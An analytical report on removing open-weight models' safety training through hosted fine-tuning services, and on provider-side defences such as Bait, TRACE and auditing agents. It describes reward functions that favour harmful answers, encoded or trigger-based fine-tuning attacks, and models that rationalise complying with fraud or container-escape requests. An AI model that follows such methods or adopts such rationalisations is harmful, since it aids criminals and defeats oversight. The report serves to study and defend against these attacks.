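Huang and colleagues used Tinker as ordinary customers. They supplied harmful requests and a reward function that favoured harmful answers, and the service generated the rollouts and updated a LoRA adapter for GPT-OSS-20B. The model's average harm ratings on the three benchmarks rose from 5.34, 0.17 and 0.25 to 53.00, 67.69 and 79.20. The paper reports an average rise of 66.42 points, but its pre-training average of 0.21 covers only the last two benchmarks. The average across all three is about 1.9, which makes the rise 64.7 points.

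The cost is plausible, since $20 pays for generating and training on about 24 million tokens with GPT-OSS-20B at Thinking Machines Lab's November 2026 prices. The paper's abstract gives Inkling as its example of a model whose safety training the attack can subvert, but the table of Tinker results covers only GPT-OSS-20B. The same number of tokens would cost roughly $240 on Inkling.

In one example from the paper, the researchers asked both the original and modified models for help with an attack that breaks out of a container, a sealed-off environment for running software. The original model refused, but the modified model complied, even though its training data contained nothing on this subject. In its written reasoning, the modified model also planned an answer instead of looking for grounds to refuse, although the reward function had scored only the final answers.

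That answer lists only general steps, and its instruction for the escape itself is to use the normal techniques. This illustrates how a model can lose its safeguards without gaining any skill. However, Huang and colleagues also report that the model could build part of such an attack automatically once they connected it to suitable tools.

A customer could mix harmful training with legitimate work. To study this, the researchers switched to their own hardware and trained small models mostly on a harmless task and partly on harmful requests. One 3-billion-parameter model's harm score rose from 6.75 to 28.6, and the model still reached 92% accuracy on the harmless task. Among three models from a single family, the larger ones had lower harm scores after training. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 37.1 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 11.2. This pattern may not hold for larger models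 or other methods. The harm score also depended on the harmless task, and was about 60 when the attack was paired with either of two other tasks.

The researchers deleted the harmful model after the experiment and committed to informing service providers before publication. As a defence, they propose testing a customer's reward function by mixing known harmful answers with the model's own.

### What a modified model keeps

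An attack that removes safeguards is less worrying if it also makes the model less capable. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes does this, but reinforcement learning usually does little damage. In HarmRLVR, average accuracy on three ordinary tests was 82.00% before training, 83.26% after reinforcement learning and 78.53% after supervised fine-tuning.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, found a much wider gap. They removed the safeguards of a Qwen model and a Llama model by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abliteration. All three methods produced near-maximum harm ratings. On a school arithmetic test, the Llama model scored 84.6% originally, 84.2% after abliteration, 81.5% after reinforcement learning and 0.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues lost only a few points with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't have to be this destructive,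 but an unskilled customer is more likely to ruin a model that way.

The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained with reinforcement learning could still recognise harm. When asked to assess a harmful request, they rated it as a policy violation that a safe assistant should refuse, about as firmly as the original models did, but they complied when given the same request directly. Adding an instruction to reflect on safety standards reduced their harmful behaviour to near the original level.

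Microsoft's results differ somewhat, perhaps partly because of the choice of models and training methods. Its researchers asked a Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and the average rating fell from 7.97 before training to 5.96 after. So the attack can shift a model's judgement as well as its behaviour, though 5.96 is still well towards the harmful end of the scale.

Either way, the safeguard is easier to restore than it would be if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognize harm. A provider that runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers could add a safety reminder to each request. It can't do that for a customer who has downloaded the weights, and a customer who removed the safeguards on purpose won't add one.

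### Losing safeguards by accident

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models that other groups had trained on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with between 60% and 95% afterward.

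Some of the models produced excuses for complying with harmful requests. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and then gave a plan. Nothing in the request suggested this, and Yong and Bach did not find phrases typical of such excuses in that model's training data. Reasoning of this kind accounted for between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Like Kabir and Tiganj's models, several of these models could identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right at least 95% of the time.

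Yong and Bach's compliance figures use a lenient threshold. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and they counted any answer rated 2 or higher as compliant. HarmRLVR counted only 5s. The DeepSeek version of Llama appears in both papers. It falls in the 60% to 95% range by Yong and Bach's measure, but between 24% and 34% by HarmRLVR's. The two papers used different requests, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it.

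The effect doesn't depend on the training method. Two of the nine models had only reinforcement learning, while others had supervised fine-tuning or both. The effect also doesn't require much data, since one affected model trained on only about 1,000 examples. A customer who uses a hosted service to improve a model's mathematics could therefore end up with a model that helps with credit card fraud, and might not notice without testing for it.

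Customers who want to limit the loss of safeguards can do so with a small amount of extra training data. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to one model's training and got refusal rates above 95%, with no loss of reasoning performance. A provider could offer something similar by default.

Accidental loss of safeguards also makes enforcement harder. A provider that finds a customer's model has stopped refusing can't infer that the customer wanted this, because the loss will often be accidental. The requests and the reward function are better evidence of intent than the resulting model.

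### Measuring the gap that safeguards conceal

A model that stops refusing becomes more useful to a criminal even if it has learned nothing new. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to estimate by how much. The authors work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI models for safety, and they define a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

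Compliance is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on a separate multiple-choice test, which uses harmless questions to measure knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The safety gap is the difference between the product of compliance and accuracy before someone removes the safeguards and the same product afterward.

The researchers applied this to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and to Qwen models with up to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology questions, while the modified ones complied with as many as 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest.

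At those extremes, removing the safeguards would raise the largest model's effective dangerous capability from about 0.04 (0.05 × 0.85) to 0.81 (0.95 × 0.85), and the smallest model's from 0.03 to 0.52. The increase is greater for the larger model because refusals had been blocking more knowledge. The same pattern appeared in the Qwen family.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a rough measure. It multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions by accuracy on harmless ones, and a model may be less accurate on the dangerous ones. The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores of weak models. Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25.

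Even if the numbers are off, a developer that tests only the released version of an open-weight model learns little about what people can do with it. Inkling, for example, scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT (its developer reports high scores as good), as high as the leading closed models, but that score no longer applies once someone fine-tunes the model.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst case

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It used its own reinforcement learning methods and assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had machine learning expertise, specialist data, good infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget.

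Refusals were easy to remove. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate close to 0% and left general ability intact.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to browse the web and answer specialist questions. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, but much of the increase came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the browser.

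The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task. It scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed OpenAI model, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests and found that it scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's best open-weight model at the time.

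gpt-oss had never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The researchers trained the model on puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, it failed every time unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses rather than a lack of hacking skill. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches.

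OpenAI had a stake in the result, since the study supported its decision to release the model. The paper states the study's limits. The training dataset was fairly small, so a better-prepared attacker might get more dangerous capability from the model. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so the comparison exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

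At Tinker's current prices, a million dollars would pay for about 21,000 of the 30-million-token runs priced earlier on gpt-oss-120b. An attacker would probably run short of good data and expertise long before running out of money. A hosted service doesn't supply the expertise to assemble such data, and Wallace and colleagues say that some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have.

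### Inkling and the moving baseline

Thinking Machines Lab similarly tested versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that the assessment included a fine-tuning study designed to bring out worst-case capabilities, and that FAR.AI tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before release.

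Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The model card does not give separate scores for the refusal-suppressed versions, so outsiders can't use it to check how close the decision was. The company also earns money when customers fine-tune Inkling, which is another reason to want those scores.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied heavily on comparison with models that were already public. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. It is a weak standard over many releases, because small increases in danger from one model to the next can add up to a level that nobody would have approved in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

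The public baseline has risen a good deal since 2025, and some strong open-weight models now refuse very little even before fine-tuning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. On cyber and biology tasks, the model trailed two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by a matter of months. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark on it.

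Outside researchers evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, which summarises their results, the model had dual-use capabilities similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer dangerous requests. With less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, an expert cut its refusals on standard harm benchmarks from 100% to 5%. That cost is not much more than the $200 it took to undo the safety training of Llama 2, a far weaker model.

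The next model, Kimi K3, did better at the kind of task that gpt-oss had failed. The news site Forkast reports that evaluators tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one out of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot AI published the weights on July 27, 2026, according to Forkast.

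The simulated networks were different from OpenAI's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that the reassuring part of OpenAI's study is out of date. In 2025 the main obstacle was the model's poor general ability to carry out long tasks, and developers have since improved that ability for commercial reasons. An attacker who starts with a stronger model needs less from fine-tuning. Tinker now offers a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a worst-case study of a model at that level would be more useful than another one of gpt-oss.

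If a model already complies with harmful requests, a hosted service has no safeguards to remove. The service could still make the model better at a particular task, but that effect has the least published evidence.

### From test scores to real harm

A high attack success rate means that another language model judged the answers harmful, not that they were correct or that anyone could act on them. The container escape from the Tinker experiment would probably get a high rating from a judge that rewards compliance, even though it leaves the hardest step to the reader. Knowledge tests do measure correctness, but they use harmless multiple-choice questions, and answering those is very different from making a weapon.

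The simulated network attacks are closer to real attacks, because the model has to carry out the steps and the software shows whether they worked. Wallace and colleagues note, however, that their simulated networks were simpler than real company networks. Biology tests are further from real attacks, because a person would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work that no text-based test covers. The case for concern is therefore stronger in cybersecurity, where a capable model can do much of the work by itself, than in biology, where it can mostly give advice.

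Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main worry. Cheap hosted training reduces the skill needed but does not change the incentive.

People outside research laboratories do modify open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues point to several "uncensored" models that anyone can download, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 from the search company Perplexity. Publishing or using such a model isn't misuse in itself, and many people want one for fiction, politics or adult material. The same paper cites a 2023 article by Falade on WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots marketed to criminals, among its sources for the point that attackers may fine-tune open-weight models. Those chatbots appeared about two years before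 Tinker, so they weren't made with it. The citation alone doesn't show how the makers trained them or whether they used another hosted service.

The experiments described here could not have linked a real crime to a model trained on a hosted service. They measure what a customer could do, not how many customers try, which would be hard to find out even after an attack. Once someone has merged a LoRA add-on into a model and moved the model to another computer, its weights may not show where it was trained. Investigators who recovered the model would probably need the provider's records to connect it to an account.

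## What a provider can see and detect during training

A provider can have extensive records of a training run. On Tinker, every prompt, answer and weight update passes through Thinking Machines Lab's systems, which also store the checkpoints. The company does not see the customer's reward function or what the customer does with a checkpoint after downloading it.

Recognising misuse in those records is harder than collecting them. A harmful job can look much like ordinary safety research, and most published detection methods are for supervised fine-tuning, where the customer supplies a finished dataset. The main exception is Bait, which Huang and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning services.

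### Prompts

The simplest check is to run a classifier over the customer's prompts to find requests that a safe model should refuse. OpenAI screens the whole training file, which can hold up to 50,000 examples, when a customer starts a job. Instead of uploading a file, Tinker customers send prompts in batches as their script requests answers from the model, so the provider can't review the full set in advance, though it could stop a run partway through.

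A provider can easily miss a few harmful prompts in a customer's training data, and may not be able to tell why they are there. Microsoft's researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on one fairly mild prompt, and a filter strict enough to catch that prompt would also block many harmless jobs. Customers also need harmful prompts for legitimate work, such as training a model to refuse more reliably. As another example, Thinking Machines Lab cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are safety classifiers fine-tuned from gpt-oss.

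Some harmful datasets look harmless to a filter that examines one example at a time. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) collects eight fine-tuning attacks from earlier research, all of which got past content moderation of the training data. Some of the attacks put the harmful material in code, and others used harmless examples to teach the model to obey a particular instruction that the customer could later combine with a harmful request.

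A suspicious prompt is a reason to examine the rest of a fine-tuning job, but harmless-looking prompts are only weak evidence that the job is safe.

### Rollouts

Reinforcement learning gives the provider evidence of misuse that it wouldn't get from supervised fine-tuning. The reward function can only reward harmful answers that the model produces during training, and the model produces them on the provider's hardware.

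A rollout check would compare the model's answers to similar prompts early and late in the run. If the model refuses nearly all of these prompts in the first cycle and complies with most of them by the twentieth, its safeguards are failing. The provider could see this before the customer had a finished model.

A provider can afford to have a model read the rollouts. Having Inkling 2 Small read all 30 million tokens of the earlier example run would cost $9, plus a little for the verdicts it writes. Reading one rollout in ten would cost 90 cents.

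Agent tasks are harder to judge. The provider sees the commands the model writes and the tool output the customer's script sends back, but not the computer the commands run on. A rollout in which a model breaks into a server might come from an authorised security test, a hacking competition or a crime. The provider may also be unable to read rollouts written in a private code.

Since ordinary training can also weaken refusals, a provider that sees compliance rising still has to find out what the customer is rewarding.

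### Rewards and the Bait defence

A reward function that consistently scores bomb-making instructions above refusals is unlikely to be an accident. But the provider might see only the scores, and a well-protected model may produce almost no harmful answers at the start of a run, which leaves the provider little to compare with the refusals.

Bait solves this by supplying the harmful answers. The provider first trains a "Bait model" that answers harmful requests. During the customer's run, the provider secretly replaces some of the rollouts in a group with the Bait model's answers and sends the whole group to the customer for scoring. Huang and colleagues' algorithm does this in about half of the groups, chosen at random.

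The provider then calculates the reward divergence:

$$\delta = \text{mean reward of the probes} - \text{mean reward of the other answers}$$

Suppose a group of 24 answers contains six probes and 18 of the model's own answers. The customer's reward function gives the probes an average of 8 out of 10 and the model's answers an average of 1.5, so the divergence is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Bait flags any group whose divergence is zero or higher, so it flags this one. If the customer were rewarding correct arithmetic, the probes might average 0 and the model's answers 6. The divergence would then be −6, and Bait would not flag the group.

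When Bait flags a group, it reverses the sign of every reward before the weight update. An answer that scored 6 for complying counts as −6, while a refusal that scored 0 stays at 0, so training favours the refusal. The probes don't enter the update, because the customer's model didn't generate them.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often Bait misses a group that a harmful reward function has scored:

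$$p_{\text{miss}} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\varepsilon$ is the number of probes, $\beta$ is the expected divergence under a harmful reward function, and $C$ is the highest possible reward. In the example, the smaller of 6 and 18 is 6, $\beta$ is 6.5 and $C$ is 10, so the exponent is −(6 × 42.25) / 200, or about −1.27. The limit is 2 × 0.28, or about 56%.

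The guarantee that Bait misses no more than 56% of harmful groups is weak. With only one probe, the formula gives a bound of 162%, which rules out nothing because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. The case for Bait therefore depends on its experimental results, which are much better than the bound.

The limit applies to a single group, but a provider deciding whether to suspend an account could pool many groups. Ten groups like the one in the example would contain 60 probes and 180 other answers. If the scores were independent, the chance of a miss would be at most about one in 160,000 by the same formula. Real scores are unlikely to be fully independent, but pooling should still make a miss much less likely.

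### How well Bait worked

Huang and colleagues tested Bait mainly on the mixed training described earlier, in which about 20% of the prompts came from a harmful dataset and the rest from a legitimate task. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

| Legitimate task | Harm score without Bait | Harm score with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
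| Card arithmetic | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Household tasks in a text-based world | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |
| Average | 49.7 | 14.5 | 68.0% | 68.6% |

Bait cut the average harm score by about 70% without reducing accuracy. On card arithmetic, the model ended up about as safe as before training, when its harm score was 6.75. Results on the other two tasks varied more between runs. The standard deviation across the three shopping runs was 14.0, so a single run could be much safer or more harmful than the average.

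These experiments all used small models, with 3 billion parameters for card arithmetic and 1.5 billion for the other two tasks. On the largest model tested, which had 8 billion, Bait lowered the harm score from 11.2 to 7.0. The researchers also retrained all of each model's weights, whereas most hosted services train LoRA add-ons. The researchers expect the results to carry over, but nobody has shown this for a model like Inkling or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

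Bait missed fewer than 10% of harmful groups throughout training, but at first it also flagged about 75% of harmless ones. Early in training, the model gets almost every problem wrong, so the probes and the model's own answers all score 0. The divergence is then exactly zero, which Bait flags as harmful. These false alarms did not hurt learning, because reversing scores that are all zero changes nothing, and they became less common as the model improved. But a provider that used the same rule to suspend customers would suspend most of them in the first hour. To avoid this, it would need to flag only groups with a clearly positive divergence, which Bait does not require.

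The overhead is moderate. Training took 3.8% longer, and memory use per GPU rose 47%, from 99 to 145 gigabytes, mostly because the Bait model must stay loaded. A provider might reduce memory use by sharing one Bait model among many customers.

Bait detects rewards for harmful answers, so it should miss accidental damage. For example, a customer who rewards only correct mathematics has a harmless reward function, even if the model stops refusing harmful requests. Bait would also flag a researcher removing safeguards for a legitimate study. Customers can evade some of the checks in this section by adapting to them, although in Huang and colleagues' tests, a customer who knew about Bait raised its miss rate only to about 30%.

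### Who runs the training loop

Bait assumes that the provider controls the rollouts and weight updates, while the customer controls the prompts and rewards. Huang and colleagues say they based this assumption on Tinker. But they had to test Bait on their own hardware, because Tinker doesn't let customers change how it does rollouts and weight updates.

Thinking Machines Lab could change them, since it runs the servers. But on Tinker the customer's script turns the scores into advantages before sending anything back, so the provider never receives a complete set of 24 raw rewards.

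The provider could still recover much of the signal from the advantages. In the earlier example, the mean of all 24 rewards is 3.125. Subtracting it gives the probes an average advantage of +4.875 and the other answers an average of −1.625, so the gap is still 6.5. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of the gap but not its sign. If the script sends all the answers back, the provider can therefore compute a version of the divergence without seeing the reward function. But scripts often leave some answers out, as the arithmetic tutorial does when every answer in a group scores the same.

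Inserting the probes is a bigger problem. A Tinker customer who asks a model for 24 answers would get 18 from that model and six from another, without being told. This would spoil the customer's measurements and could easily ruin a research project. Reversing the rewards would go further, because the service would train the model in the opposite direction from the one the customer specified. Thinking Machines Lab promises in Tinker's documentation to carry out the exact computation in the customer's script, so it could hardly introduce Bait without changing what it sells.

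Reward probing suits services that run the scoring themselves. Prime Intellect's Lab runs the customer's rubric, so the company could use it to score a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, then compare the scores before training begins. This wouldn't alter the customer's rollouts or updates. OpenAI could do the same with its graders, but it is closing that service. Other providers are copying Tinker's interface, where the check is hardest to apply.

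### The finished checkpoint

A provider that can't inspect the rewards can still test the trained model. After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, self-harm instructions and threatening harassment. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. OpenAI also runs safety screening on models from paused jobs.

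This kind of test catches accidental damage as well as deliberate attacks, and the provider doesn't need to know how the customer trained the model. But it finds only the behaviour that its questions bring out. Egler and colleagues examined a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to play an "absolutely obedient" character. It gave harmful answers to 10% of the test questions when given an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, and to 84% when given the instruction from its training data. The original model gave harmful answers to 0% with that same training instruction.

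OpenAI can test a model before anyone uses it, but a Tinker customer can export checkpoints during a run, so a test at the end may come too late.

Some newer methods examine the model's internals instead of its answers. *CANARY* (2026) compares the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. It argues that harmful training detectably changes this activity even when only 1% to 5% of the examples were harmful, too few to show up reliably in ordinary safety tests.

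*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that examines only how fine-tuning changed the weights, without running the model. On a LoRA service, that change is the adapter, which the provider already has.

To use TRACE, the provider trains reference add-ons from the same base model. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and some learn harmless skills such as mathematics. TRACE averages the add-ons that comply into a harmful reference, then averages each of the other two kinds and combines those averages into a non-harmful reference. It then finds the mixture of the two references that best matches the customer's add-on. If the best match uses 0.6 of the harmful reference and 0.2 of the non-harmful one, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

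In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this score rose almost perfectly in step with the share of harmful training examples. TRACE could also distinguish models that had learned to comply with harmful prompts from models that had learned to refuse them, even when the prompts were identical. This distinction, which a prompt filter can't make, would help a provider avoid flagging customers who use harmful prompts to make models safer.

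Bao and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. TRACE had an AUROC of at least 0.91 in all four of their main settings, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for their version of CANARY. On models with a hidden trigger, TRACE's AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, but adding examples of triggered models to the references raised it to 0.72.

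TRACE has not been tested on reinforcement learning, which Bao and colleagues leave for future work. Reinforcement learning may change the weights in a different pattern, so a provider would have to repeat the experiments before relying on TRACE for a service like Tinker. The provider would also need a new set of references for every base model it offers. Four to eight of each kind were enough in the paper. That many would be cheap for a small model but expensive for one with a trillion parameters.

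A high AUROC also doesn't give the provider a usable cut-off between safe and dangerous scores. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested detectors on 312 checkpoints from four model families, looking for training that had made a model misbehave broadly. On Mistral, the simplest detector ranked every dangerous checkpoint above every safe one, but its cut-off was so low that it flagged all 45 safe checkpoints. On Qwen, the same detector's cut-off was too high, and it missed all eight dangerous checkpoints. A more flexible detector did better overall, with 3.2% false alarms and 6.2% misses, but it still missed half of the dangerous Qwen checkpoints. A provider that offers more than 20 models would have to set and check the cut-off separately for each.

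### Auditing the whole job

A human investigator would look at the training data, form a suspicion and then question the model about it. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that does this. One of those colleagues, Schulman, works at Thinking Machines Lab, so at least one provider knows the method well.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a safety benchmark and write code. It could also adapt the benchmark to a suspected attack, for instance by adding an unusual instruction found in the training data. At the end of each audit, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

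The researchers tested the agent on models from the eight attacks and from five harmless jobs, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged with the cut-off set to allow a given rate of false alarms.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
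| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a benchmark adapted to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All the main tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark did badly by itself, for the same reason that the "absolutely obedient" model looked fairly safe under an ordinary instruction. Detection improved most when the agent could use what it had learned from the data. It worked out one of the secret codes from a few examples, asked the model a harmful question in that code and decoded the harmful reply.

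The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs, and those audits covered only five models. A provider with thousands of customers would meet many kinds of job that the test did not include, and its false alarm rate could easily be several times higher.

Some of the false alarms also pointed to real safety problems. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. One trained on the popular Alpaca dataset listed ways to destroy property when the agent asked in a simple code, though the original model had refused. Neither customer would have intended any harm, but both models had become less safe. These alarms count as errors only if the provider is looking for malicious customers rather than unsafe models.

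A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job. Running ten audits and having another agent review them raised the detection rate, with no false alarms, from 5.6% to 49.4%. This required only the training data and the ability to query the models. It would presumably cost more than $10 per job, which is a lot for a $20 training run but reasonable for one that has already raised suspicion.

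All of these jobs used supervised fine-tuning. For a reinforcement learning job on Tinker, the agent would have to work from logs of prompts, rollouts and advantages instead of a dataset. Those logs arguably hold more evidence than a dataset, since they include the model's own answers and show which ones training favoured. An experiment on them would be more useful to providers than another study of uploaded files.

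### Use after training

A provider can keep monitoring a finished model if the customer runs it on the provider's servers. It can screen requests and answers, as companies do for ordinary chatbots, and look for signs of misuse such as a stream of phishing emails. This gives more direct evidence of real harm than any other check. For example, a model with no safeguards that is used only to write crime fiction would look very different from one used to write malware.

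Thinking Machines Lab says an advantage of hosted fine-tuning over releasing weights is that the provider "can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access." That is true while the model stays on the provider's servers, but once a customer downloads a checkpoint, the provider can't see requests to that copy or revoke access to it.

A malicious customer who plans to download the model exposes only the training run to the provider, so checks on prompts, rollouts and rewards matter more than they would on a closed service. Monitoring later use is more likely to catch people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves or don't think anyone is watching.

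### False alarms at scale

Malicious jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose customers run 10,000 jobs, about as many as Prime Intellect's users ran while Lab was in beta, and ten are malicious. A check that detects 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag nine malicious jobs and about 200 legitimate ones.

- It catches 10 × 0.90 = 9 malicious jobs.
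- It wrongly flags 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8, or about 200, harmless ones.

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or 4%, would be real. Spending an hour on each alarm would take one employee more than five weeks of full-time work. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100 harmless jobs. None of the tests described here included enough harmless jobs to establish a rate that low.

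At Egler and colleagues' best rates (56.2% detection and 1% false alarms), the provider would catch five or six of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 100 others. The number of malicious jobs is a guess, and the share of real alarms depends heavily on it. With 100 malicious jobs out of 10,000, the check with 90% detection would catch 90 and wrongly flag 198, so nearly a third of the alarms would be real.

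If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about eight of the nine real cases and leave only four false alarms. In practice, the two checks would make some of the same mistakes. For example, a security company training a model to find software flaws would probably look suspicious in its prompts, rollouts and rewards, so another automated check might not clear it.

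The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the provider responds. Suspending an account could halt a customer's business, so it calls for strong evidence. Adding a few safe examples to the training data, as Yong and Bach did, puts little burden on the customer and would be a sensible response to a weak signal. It would also repair some of the accidental damage that causes false alarms. On Tinker, the provider could only suggest this, because the customer decides what goes into training.

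### What the policies cover

OpenAI publishes a fairly specific account of its checks, while Thinking Machines Lab mostly reserves the right to carry out checks. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to review customers' activity and content, by automated or manual means, for compliance and for trust and safety. The terms don't specify what it reviews or how often. The company may well do more than it discloses, since publishing the details would help people avoid detection, but customers and outsiders can't tell from the terms whether it reviews anything.

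The terms forbid illegal and fraudulent uses, the promotion of violence, and anything else the company considers harmful, but they do not specifically forbid removing a model's safeguards. For Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as help with weapons or malicious code. Models from other developers come with their own terms, to which Thinking Machines Lab says it is not a party. A customer who trains Inkling to stop refusing requests in order to write malware therefore breaks an explicit rule, while doing the same to a Qwen model on the same service breaks only the general terms until the customer produces the malware.

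The company can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. It normally gives departing customers 30 days to export their data, but doesn't promise this to those it expels for a breach. A provider that detects misuse early could therefore keep the customer from retrieving any checkpoints still on its servers.

Some customers have permission to do what a detector would flag. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, enough for 2,500 runs at the $20 that Huang and colleagues spent. The suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training and estimates of the worst that a modified model can do. Both involve attacking safeguards on purpose, so these jobs could look identical to real attacks in the logs. The provider can tell them apart because it knows who received a grant.

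### Confidentiality

Companies fine-tune models on material they would not show a competitor, such as legal files, source code and trading strategies. Thinking Machines Lab says security-sensitive industries are strongly interested in custom models. It offers them encryption and private network connections, and promises never to train on customers' content.

A provider can monitor training without breaking these promises. Thinking Machines Lab's terms treat customers' confidential datasets as protected information but allow the company to review content, so customers have agreed to both. A large customer can negotiate its own contract, which overrides the standard terms where they conflict, and may well ask for less monitoring. If its provider refuses, the customer may find another that agrees.

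The company's commitment not to use customer content to develop or improve its technologies could, however, limit how good its monitoring gets. Read literally, it would stop the company from training a better misuse detector on the harmful jobs it has caught. The company can use technical and usage data more freely, but that data shows how much a customer trained and when, and reveals little about what the model learned. Providers could write a narrow exception for confirmed misuse, which few honest customers would have reason to oppose.

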